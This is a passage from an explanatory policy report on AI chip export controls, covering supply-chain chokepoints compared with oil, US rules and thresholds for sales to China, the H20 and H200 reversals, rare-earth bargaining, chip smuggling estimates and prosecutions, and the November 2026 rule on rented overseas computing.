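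The fourth property, a concentrated supply chain, is the only one that clearly favors restricting chips over restricting oil, so the case that chips are easier to restrict depends almost entirely on it. The other three explain why governments restrict chips rather than algorithms. Sastry and colleagues argue that concentration also strengthens those three. For instance, inspectors can count chips more easily at one company's factories than at fifty companies' factories. Sastry and colleagues add that supply is inelastic because new capacity takes so long to build.

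### The leakage formula applied to chips

When one small country cut its oil output in the earlier example, other producers held 98 percent of the market and about 45 percent of the cut survived. Suppose instead that the companies making 90 percent of the world's AI chips cut their output together. Outsiders then have 10 percent of the market, and with the same elasticities:

surviving share = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.10 × 0.5) = 89 percent

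The elasticities come from the oil example, and there is no strong reason to think they are the same for chips. The table shows how much the result depends on outsiders' ability to expand production, with the elasticity of demand kept at −0.4.

| Outsiders' market share | Outsiders' elasticity of supply | Share of the cut that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 98% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 89% |
| 10% | 2 | 67% |
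| 10% | 5 | 44% |
| 30% | 2 | 40% |

Outsiders could hardly increase production in the first year or two, before any new factories opened. If they could buy machines freely, a high chip price might later raise their elasticity to 5, and as much of the cut would leak as in the oil example. Their market share would also rise, as in the last row. Without EUV machines, their elasticity and market share would stay closer to the values at the top of the table for longer. The 89 percent is therefore a reasonable guess for the first several years of a limit, but too optimistic for a permanent limit unless governments also control the machines.

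The formula is the same for oil and chips. If the countries producing 90 percent of the world's oil cut production together, the net reduction would also be 89 percent of their cut. But more governments would have to agree on oil than on chips. The 20 countries in the Production Gap Report produce a little over 82 percent of the world's fossil fuels, so even an agreement among all of them would leave out a larger share of the market than TSMC's rivals hold in advanced chips.

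All these figures describe a total limit, and the formula is of little use for analyzing denial. Suppose a country used to buy 20 percent of the world's chips, and the makers of 90 percent now refuse to supply it. The outsiders, who make the other 10 percent, could sell it their whole output, and their old customers could switch to the companies that refuse to supply it. The country would get back half of its chips without anyone building a factory. So outsiders with 10 percent of the market would barely weaken a total limit but could badly weaken denial, especially if they were already in the target country.

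### The 2025 dispute about oil

Three AI policy researchers argued online in 2025 about how far the comparison with oil holds. David Manheim had written that restrictions on chips could only slightly change where the chips ended up, just as sanctions could not stop other countries from buying Russian oil. He thought chips would go wherever they earned the most, and that the countries that gained most from AI would be those that used it best.

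Peter Wildeford, who works on chip export policy, replied that the controls did not have to be perfect, because a tenfold advantage in compute would let the United States run ten times as many AI agents as China even if their models were equally good. He also thought Manheim's example showed that leaky restrictions can hurt, since Russia had to sell its oil for 15 to 20 dollars a barrel below the world price. Chips, he argued, were much easier to control than oil because few companies could make them and the know-how was hard to acquire.

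Manheim answered that oil extraction also had concentrated producers, long development times and specialist knowledge. Erich Grunewald, who has studied chip smuggling, disagreed. He argued that oil had no equivalent to ASML, which makes all EUV machines, to TSMC, which makes roughly 90 percent of the most advanced processors, or to Nvidia, which has a share of roughly 90 percent in data-centre chips.

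Grunewald is plainly right about today's oil industry. Manheim then suggested that Standard Oil in the late nineteenth century and the "Seven Sisters" in the 1950s had held roughly similar positions, but he did not think his case depended on this. He thought the long-term winners from oil were the countries that used it to build up their industry, and that the companies that pumped and refined it mattered less, however rich they became.

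Japan and West Germany partly support his argument, since both grew rich after the war on imported oil. But they could do so only because suppliers kept selling it to them, whereas the American embargo of 1941 had restricted Japan's access to oil. Grunewald made a similar point about the Second World War, arguing that armies could not fight without fuel. He also argued that AI developers who rent their chips are at a disadvantage, because they have less control over them and their supplier can cut them off.

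Manheim conceded that rented computing was much less of a commodity than he had assumed, and that American restrictions did stop Chinese companies from getting large amounts of it. He also came to think that where a chip was made mattered more than he had first allowed, because a buyer cannot fully check a finished chip for hidden weaknesses. In a note added to his original essay, he wrote that export controls probably would make a difference. He still doubted that policies to bring chip factories to the United States would do so, and he still expected heavy Chinese investment to weaken the chokepoints over a decade or more.

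### How the oil majors lost control

Standard Oil controlled about 90 percent of American oil refining around 1880, a share much like TSMC's in advanced chips. It was a chokepoint in the same sense, because drillers needed a refinery and a way to get their oil there, and Standard Oil controlled most of the pipelines too. Its share of refining had already fallen to about 65 percent when the Supreme Court broke it up in 1911. Drillers had found huge new fields in Texas and elsewhere, and new companies such as Gulf and Texaco had built refineries to serve them. Standard Oil had also been losing customers abroad to Russian oil since the 1880s.

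The Seven Sisters were five American companies, the British company now called BP, and the Anglo-Dutch company Shell. In the early 1950s they produced nearly nine tenths of the oil outside the United States and the communist countries. When Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, the companies refused to handle Iranian oil, kept most other buyers away, and pumped more in Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Iran's exports almost stopped and recovered only after a coup in 1953 and a new agreement with the companies.

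Twenty years later the same tactic no longer worked. Smaller oil companies had spread around the world, and the Soviet Union had begun to export more. By the early 1970s the seven companies' share of production had fallen to about 70%. In 1970 the Libyan government ordered one of the newcomers, Occidental, to pump less until it agreed to pay more. Occidental had almost no other oil outside the United States, so it gave in, and the larger companies soon had to follow. Other governments made similar demands. Within a decade Iraq, Kuwait, Venezuela and Saudi Arabia had taken over most or all of the companies' fields.

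Competition therefore weakened the majors first, and then host governments took over the oil fields. Manheim is right that oil once had concentrated owners, and the two episodes suggest that such control can last for decades before it fails. But neither Standard Oil nor the Seven Sisters had a position comparable to ASML's, because other companies could drill a well or build a refinery once they found oil and raised the money.

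Governments have seized oil fields, but that would be hard to repeat with chips. A government that seized an oil field could hire engineers and keep pumping. One that seized a chip factory would soon need spare parts, chemicals and technical help from the companies whose property it had taken, and ASML's factories are in the Netherlands, an American ally. Taiwan is the weak point because a war there could destroy or shut down the plants that everyone depends on, though the attacker would not gain a working chip industry. The chip chokepoints are more likely to be weakened by competitors building their own supply, as Standard Oil was.

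## What chip export controls restrict, and why they have been tightened and loosened

The United States fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips it needs, according to the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). Yet American officials decide whether a Chinese company may buy a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because TSMC cannot make it without American technology.

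### How American rules reach a chip made in Taiwan

Export rules usually apply to goods leaving the country that wrote them. The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to goods that companies make abroad with American technology. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's legal text, the controls cover a foreign-made item if it is the "direct product" of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant where an essential piece of equipment is itself the product of such technology.

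Nvidia's H200 meets both conditions. Nvidia designs it with American software, and TSMC makes it with machines from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Whether a sale needs a licence then depends on the chip's performance, the destination, the buyer and the use. A German university can usually buy H200s without a licence, but a Chinese university needs one.

TSMC follows the American rules because it would soon be in trouble without American machines, spare parts and software. In 2020 the United States used a version of the rule against the Chinese company Huawei, then TSMC's second-largest customer. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders that May and made its last deliveries in September. If a Japanese company sold a good substitute for every American machine and program, TSMC could build a factory beyond the rule's reach, so the rule, like the chokepoints, depends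 on there being few suppliers.

### Measuring a chip's performance

The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

The H200 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840. It does about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same score.

Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send China a data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. They also need one for many smaller chips with high performance per square millimetre, because a buyer could otherwise get around the limit by wiring many small chips together. Since January 2026, the Bureau has been able to approve sales to China case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory is slow enough.

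| Chip | TPP | American rules on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | Below the 2023 threshold, but needs a licence since April 2025 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,032 | None, since Huawei sells it inside China |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,840 | Case-by-case review |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | Case-by-case review |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | Presumption of denial |

Reuters' explainer *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* gives the scores for the H200 and the Huawei chip. A low score does not guarantee that a chip is exempt from controls, because officials can require a licence for a single product by informing the company that sells it, as with the H20.

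### Memory and chipmaking machines

Other rules cover what China would need to make its own AI chips. In December 2024 the Bureau put high-bandwidth memory on its control list, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. Most of this memory comes from South Korea, so controlling it also depends on the foreign direct product rule.

The October 2022 rules required licences for items going to Chinese factories that made advanced chips. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* explains that the Bureau extended these controls to foreign-made machines in December 2024. For certain Chinese factories, a foreign machine now falls under the rules if it contains a chip made with American technology, as practically every modern machine does.

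Controls on chips take effect quickly. A company that cannot buy them is short of compute within months, and can order again as soon as officials lift the controls. Controls on chipmaking machines mostly affect how many chips China can make years later. Chip controls also depend on machine controls, because a ban on chips alone would give Chinese chipmakers a large market without foreign competition while leaving them free to buy the equipment to serve it.

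After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Western governments imposed a similar control on oil by restricting equipment for Russian deepwater, Arctic and shale projects. Russia's total output still rose to a record in 2019, because its existing fields did not need the restricted equipment. China's chip factories likewise keep the machines they already have, but they need better ones to catch up with TSMC.

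### From October 2022 to the AI Diffusion Rule

American policy had long been to stay a generation or two ahead of China in chips. In September 2022 President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the country should instead keep as large a lead as possible. The Bureau issued its first broad controls the next month. They covered chips, chipmaking equipment and items for Chinese supercomputers, according to Converge Digest's *Summary of new US multilateral controls*.

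The 2022 rules restricted a chip only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia gave the H800 slower connections. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended this workaround by removing the connection-speed test. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a much lower total processing performance (TPP) but fast memory, so it still runs trained models well.

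The United States needed its allies to restrict chipmaking machines too, because Japanese and Dutch toolmakers could otherwise have taken the orders that American companies lost. The Dutch government was already keeping ASML's EUV machines out of China, which CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* says should in principle stop Chinese factories from making chips at the two- and three-nanometre level. In 2023 Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands began to require them for some ASML machines of an older type.

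Japan and the Netherlands had commercial reasons to refuse to match American export controls. China accounted for more than a third of the Dutch company ASML's sales in 2024. But American law could reach Japanese and Dutch companies anyway, so Washington could offer exemptions. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) reports that both countries got exemptions from the December 2024 rules on chipmaking machines and were expected to announce their own controls in return. CSIS, an American research institute, warns that allied companies may still be able to trade with China through subsidiaries abroad.

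The South Korean companies Samsung and SK hynix own large memory factories in China, and the United States has given them special permission to keep supplying these with equipment. Taiwan relies on American weapons for its defence, so it is hard for it to refuse Washington, even though TSMC loses Chinese orders because of the controls. Both countries also gain when the United States lets Nvidia sell more chips, since TSMC makes every H200 and each one contains six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which Samsung and SK hynix make.

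In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could have bought chips freely, most other countries would have faced a cap on purchases, and countries such as China would have remained shut out. Its purposes included stopping Chinese companies from getting chips through third countries and keeping the largest AI data centres in the United States and allied countries.

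The AI Diffusion Rule came closer than any other American measure to rationing chips worldwide, but it was still a way to deny chips to other countries, because it set no limit on the United States itself.

It also restricted many friendly countries, including Poland and Switzerland. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and American partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau formally rescinded most of it in November 2026. A government that restricts chip sales to every country risks disputes with all of them at once, and controls aimed only at rivals have proved easier to keep.

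### The H20 and China's rare earths

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. Three months later the administration agreed to let sales resume.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied Trump in person, arguing that America was better off if China depended on American chips than if it did without them. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes a split between national security officials and technology executives, who had come to see the controls as costing them earnings. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software that goes with them.

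China had also found its own chokepoint in rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets for cars, missiles and factory equipment. It refines about 90 percent of the world's supply. In April 2025, in response to Trump's tariffs, it began to require export licences for seven of these metals, and within weeks some foreign car factories had to pause production. The United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China in late May, then lifted the restriction in early July after China agreed to speed up its rare-earth licences. Lutnick linked the decision on the H20 to the same negotiations.

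In October 2025 China announced much wider controls. Some would have required licences for goods made in other countries with small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much like the American foreign direct product rule. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of the month, and China suspended the new controls for a year. In return, the United States suspended a rule extending its restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

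In November 2026 China extended its pause on rare earth export curbs by only two months (Fitzgerald, 2026, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*), and it can easily end the pause. Other countries can mine and refine rare earths, but new mines and refineries take years to build, so China's chokepoint has given it time, as America's chokepoint in the chip supply chain has.

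### Allowing sales of the H200

On 8 December 2025, less than six weeks after the Busan meeting, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, but he still refused to allow sales of the newer Blackwell chips. In *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*, the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, called this an attempted compromise between strengthening Nvidia's market share and protecting the American lead in AI.

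A lot of money was at stake. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) put unconstrained Chinese demand at 40 to 50 billion dollars. The truce with China gave Trump another reason to allow the exports. Nobody outside the White House can say how much each reason mattered, but the timing suggests both did.

Under the January 2026 rule, exports may not exceed half the number of chips shipped to American customers, and an exporter must show that the buyer will screen its own customers and will not use the chips for military purposes. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment in the United States. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) points out that only exports from the United States qualify, and that direct shipments from Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial.

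This detour also brings in revenue. The day after the Bureau announced its rule, Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on imports of chips in the same performance range. Chips for American data centres, research and most other domestic uses are exempt, so the tariff falls mainly on chips that will be re-exported. If customs officers value an H200 at 30,000 dollars, the importer pays 7,500 dollars. Importers can often reclaim the duty on goods they re-export, but the White House's proclamation rules this out for these chips.

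The tariff therefore works much like a tax on exports to China, which the US Constitution bars the government from imposing directly. It also gives the government a financial interest in the sales it is supposed to restrict. If demand matches TechInsights' estimate, the government's 25 percent share would be at least $10 billion.

### How far the sales could shrink the American lead

The most detailed estimate comes from the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by an American research institute that opposed the sales. Hopper is the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the H200. The estimate compares how much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 each country would get:

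| Scenario for chips made in 2026 | American lead over China |
|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 21 to 49 times |
| Unlimited H200 sales, 8-bit calculations | 4.0 to 1.3 times |
| Unlimited H200 sales, American companies also use 4-bit calculations | 6.7 to 2.1 times |

The last two rows differ because Blackwell chips can do fast calculations with 4-bit numbers and the H200 cannot. Within each row, the result depends mainly on how much China buys. The Institute for Progress assumes that Chinese companies would spend as much on H200s as they would have on a restricted Blackwell chip, and would get 70 percent as much computing power for the money. It also assumes that Beijing would add up to $15 billion in subsidies and that some Blackwells would be smuggled. In some scenarios factories have no spare capacity, so each chip made for China leaves fewer for America and its allies.

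The ratio falls so steeply because China makes so few chips itself. Suppose Chinese factories produce 1 unit of computing power and American buyers get 21. If China buys another 4 units, the American lead falls from 21 times to 4.2 times (21 divided by 5), even if American buyers get as many chips as before. If those 4 units would otherwise have gone to American buyers, the lead falls to 3.4 times (17 divided by 5).

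These figures cover only one year's production. American companies also own most of the chips made earlier, so their lead in total computing power would shrink more slowly. The estimate also assumes unlimited sales, but the January rule sets a ceiling. According to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, Nvidia may have sold about 2 million H200s in the United States, which would put the ceiling, half that number, at about 1 million. A later analysis by the Institute for Progress reaches the same number and calculates that a million chips would give China about four times the computing power of its own production that year, which matches the purchase of 4 units in the example.

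### What China actually bought

China bought far less than the American rules allowed. Even before the January rule took effect, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said China was rejecting the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). The United States approved sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, but Beijing also required import licences and was slow to grant them.

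The first Nvidia H200 chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, and that Beijing required the companies to keep most of them outside the mainland. Hong Kong was the obvious place, but it did not have enough electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

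Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval.

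At roughly $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 chips, so most of the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong cannot have been part of that quarter's sales. Nvidia may have sold them earlier or not yet counted them as sold, or the 600,000 figure may be too high.

If about 100,000 chips reached the mainland, or 10,000 for each approved company, China would have 1.4 units in the example instead of 1, and the American lead would fall from 21 times to 15. If Beijing also let in the 600,000 from Hong Kong, the lead would fall to about 5.5 times. For most of 2026, then, the Chinese government did more than the American one to keep H200s out of China.

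### The arguments over loosening

Supporters of the sales think a ban gives Chinese chipmakers customers they could not win in open competition. They argue that Huawei will find it harder to sell its chips if Chinese developers write software for Nvidia's, and that Nvidia can spend its Chinese income on research. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau, said that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). Huang called conceding the Chinese market a disservice to the country, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

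Critics reply that China is short of chips, so American sales would add to Chinese production rather than replace it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that, even on very generous assumptions about Huawei's output, the company would produce only 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The Institute for Progress expects the Chinese government to guarantee customers for Huawei by telling companies to buy Chinese chips, whatever the US government does.

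Beijing's behaviour gives each side some support. It blocked most of the H200s even though Chinese companies needed them, as the critics would expect from a government determined to become self-sufficient. But it would have had less reason to block them if American sales did not hurt Chinese chipmakers. Beijing may also have worried about hidden weaknesses in the chips, or about relying on a supplier that Washington could cut off again.

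That last worry is a serious problem for the policy of keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips. The policy gives the United States power over those companies only if it might stop selling to them, and each time it does stop, they have more reason to switch to Huawei. The H20 went from legal to banned and back to legal within four months. Lutnick's remark about addiction made the problem worse by angering Chinese officials, who told companies not to buy the chip.

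Critics of loosening the controls have a stronger case for 2026, because Chinese factories could not have replaced a million Nvidia H200s that year. Supporters have a better argument about the long run, when Chinese chipmakers' income and experience will matter more. But loosening can slow those chipmakers only if Beijing lets Nvidia take their customers, which it has so far refused to do.

Frequent changes also cause problems for allies. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan cannot plan their own industries around a policy that keeps shifting. The Dutch government has to explain to ASML why it should give up Chinese orders while Nvidia is allowed to sell to China. This is politically difficult, even though a chipmaking machine helps China for much longer than a chip does.

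### Why chip controls are easy to impose and easy to trade away

The January rule took effect two days after the Bureau of Industry and Security announced it. The Bureau notes in the rule that American law exempts such rules from the usual requirements for public comment and a delay before they apply. The Bureau can tighten the controls just as quickly. No comparable office exists for oil. Even OPEC, which can move faster than any climate treaty, needs about a dozen governments to agree on a cut.

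This speed is useful in a negotiation. A US president can restore China's access to chips or design software within days, and in 2025 the president offered to do so in exchange for rare earths. Denmark could not have made such a trade with its drilling ban, because no other country would have given up much for a little more Danish oil. A few producers that together control enough oil can also bargain with it. Arab exporters stopped selling oil to the United States in October 1973 and resumed in March 1974, after American diplomats negotiated an Israeli withdrawal from part of Egypt's territory.

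Chip controls serve a country's own interests more directly than leaving oil in the ground does. A country that gives up oil income receives only a small part of the climate benefit. But if the United States slows a rival's military AI, it gets much of the benefit. This helps explain why it accepted billions of dollars in lost sales and acted in 2022 before its allies had agreed to join. The allies get less of the benefit, so the United States had to persuade them with exemptions and threats to impose its own rules.

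Rivalry with China also limits how far a president can loosen the controls. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that members of both American parties want tighter controls, and that senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for chip sales to China. In November 2026 the Bureau tightened the rules on rented computing in the same week that Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The two leaders were friendly but did not settle their disputes over AI chips and export controls, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. New Zealand's ban on oil exploration had no similar group of supporters in the party that repealed it.

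## Smuggling, foreign subsidiaries and rented computing

A ban on selling AI chips to China makes them more expensive there than elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists alleged smuggling cases. In one, a broker in China arranged an order for 2,400 Nvidia H100s at 120 million dollars, or 50,000 dollars each, while the manufacturer's price was about 25,000 dollars. Someone who bought the chips at the manufacturer's price and sold them at the broker's would have had about 60 million dollars to cover costs and profit.

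Evasion pays if this gap is larger than the expected cost of evading:

v − p > c + q × f

Smuggling a chip is profitable when the gap between what a forbidden buyer will pay and the lawful price exceeds the cost of evasion plus the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose evasion costs 5,000 dollars a chip and the penalty is 60,000. With a price gap of 25,000 dollars, smuggling is profitable unless smugglers expect to get caught at least a third of the time. If officials do catch that many, fewer chips get through and the price in China rises, which makes smuggling harder to deter. If the price reached 70,000 dollars a chip, widening the gap to 45,000, the chance of getting caught would have to be two thirds.

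A limit on total chip production would raise the price for every buyer, so nobody could profit by moving chips from permitted buyers to forbidden ones. The higher price would instead give factories a reason to make more than their share.

The Financial Times reported in September 2024 that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which suggests that some chip models had already reached China in large numbers.

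### Estimates of smuggling

Researchers have to extrapolate from known cases, because nobody counts smuggled chips. The best-known estimate for 2024 comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. The estimate ranges from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. It is based on a Monte Carlo simulation of two kinds of smuggling: small lots that middlemen buy from resellers, and large orders by cloud companies that pass some of the chips on. The simulation used press reports to set ranges for the number of sellers and the size of their orders.

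As a rough check, the CNAS researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The advertised stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though sellers may exaggerate.

Epoch AI's newer estimate is that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents, a unit that weights each chip by its speed, were smuggled through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The estimate combines two approaches. One starts from chips that allegedly left lawful supply chains and gives a median of about 530,000. The other uses the number of Chinese sellers and how much each one sells, and gives a median of about 700,000.

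Most of the uncertainty is about how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that journalists and investigators have detected between 10 and 80 percent of it. If 200,000 H100 equivalents from the known cases reached China, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and 2 million at 10 percent.

The known cases are uncertain. Public allegations add up to about 282,000 H100 equivalents, and two cases account for nearly 90 percent of that total. The estimates are also only partly independent. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk calculated a total of 452,000 through 2025 by starting from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS model. All three could therefore share the same mistake about the number of sellers.

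### Prosecutions and the Megaspeed investigation

American prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to the Department of Justice (2026). In the largest case, they allege that employees of the American server maker Supermicro sent servers worth 2.5 billion dollars to a company that passed most of them on to China. In the indictment, prosecutors specifically allege that servers worth 510 million dollars arrived there, and Epoch AI assumes that at least half of the full amount did.

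The other large case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that rents out computing power from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere. According to Bloomberg, it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025. Nvidia's inspections of its sites accounted for only about 86,000. The other 50,000 would have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s, because most were probably newer models. They may have gone to China, but they could also be in storage or at a site that inspectors did not visit, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were smuggled.

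The US Department of Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for sales records, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company that month and interviewed its chief executive. The Department of Justice then took over the criminal investigation and has not yet announced any charges against the company.

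Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that the former chief executive had committed offences over suspected false declarations, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information about her role. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that the company has announced an audit of its restricted chips, and that a Chinese national faces separate charges over 917 smuggled servers.

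The case has exposed a disagreement inside the American government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid upsetting relations with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). If he is right, the truce with China weakened both the export rules and their enforcement.

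Enforcement also costs little compared with the trade it is meant to stop. CNAS calculates that smugglers probably made about $140 million from just three reported cases, while the Bureau of Industry and Security had about $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls, which cover many other goods, including parts for Russian weapons.

### Chips owned by subsidiaries abroad

A Chinese company can use chips without bringing them into China. It can set up a subsidiary in Malaysia, buy chips for a data centre there and run its computing jobs on them over the internet.

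Rules from October 2023 already required a licence for such purchases, because they covered companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operated. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 replaced them with a worldwide licensing requirement. When the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the new rule, it did not make clear whether the old requirement still applied. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, this remained unclear until the Bureau issued further rules.

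Some exporters seem to have taken this as permission. According to The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*, one person in the industry told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips might have reached Chinese-linked companies abroad in the following year. A single unnamed source is weak evidence for a number that large, and estimates of rented computing may include some of the same chips.

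On 31 May 2026 the Bureau issued guidance that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going. The guidance did not require data centres to switch off chips they already had, and it allowed suppliers to keep servicing them. Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies therefore kept the chips they had bought, but they had to rent computing power from someone else to expand lawfully.

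### Why renting was mostly legal

The United States wrote its export controls for goods that cross borders. For nearly twenty years, officials had not treated the sale of cloud computing as an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. A Malaysian company could lawfully import Nvidia chips, keep them in Malaysia and rent them to a Chinese developer. The developer could still break the law by hiding its identity or renting while under American sanctions.

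The business magazine Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026) cites people who work in data centres as saying that many Chinese developers had compromised by training their models abroad, since training takes the most computing power, and running them for users in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

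Tencent agreed to rent about 100,000 advanced chips from the American company Oracle for five years for about $7 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited in *华为昇腾与DeepSeek深化协作* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu. That is about $14,000 per chip per year, or $1.60 an hour. ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200s in Malaysia through another provider. The British company Nscale has leases worth about $3 billion with Chinese customers, including one that gives Tencent 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026).

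American attention grew in July 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of using GB300s in Thailand to train its new model, Kimi K3. Soon afterwards, the Bureau's investigators started checking rented computing in Southeast Asia.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau's interim final rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in the countries under American arms embargoes, including China. The threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000, added up across all the chips that serve such customers.

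| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips that reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,840 | 758 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 330 |
| Nvidia GB300 | about 60,000 | about 200 |

The GB300 figure assumes 15,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers. A cluster of 758 H200s uses about one megawatt, so the threshold is very low compared with the size of recent deals. Tencent's 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia amount to thirty times the threshold. An operator cannot avoid it by splitting the chips between several buildings, because linked data centres that share work count as one.

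The second part of the rule covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips there even if no Chinese customer is involved. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments, which they must do monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Oracle can therefore still get chips for Malaysia without this licence, but the first part of the rule applies if it wants to rent enough of them to Tencent.

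Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threat gives the Bureau influence over how companies use chips that left the United States long ago. The Bureau may have trouble forcing a Malaysian company to disconnect a customer, but it can stop the company from buying more chips.

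The law firm Morrison Foerster says the Bureau makes contestable claims about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were lawful, so operators who thought they were following the rules now have to consider whether they broke them. The firm also expects disputes over the rule's threshold and over which data centres count as linked. The Bureau invited comments only after issuing the rule, and will accept them until 19 January 2027.

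Others object to its cost for Southeast Asia. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that Chinese companies dominate the region's rental market and that the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. She expects the companies that financed the region's building boom to lose money along with their Chinese tenants. The AI Diffusion Rule also imposed costs on friendly countries, but on far more of them.

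The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen that happen before.

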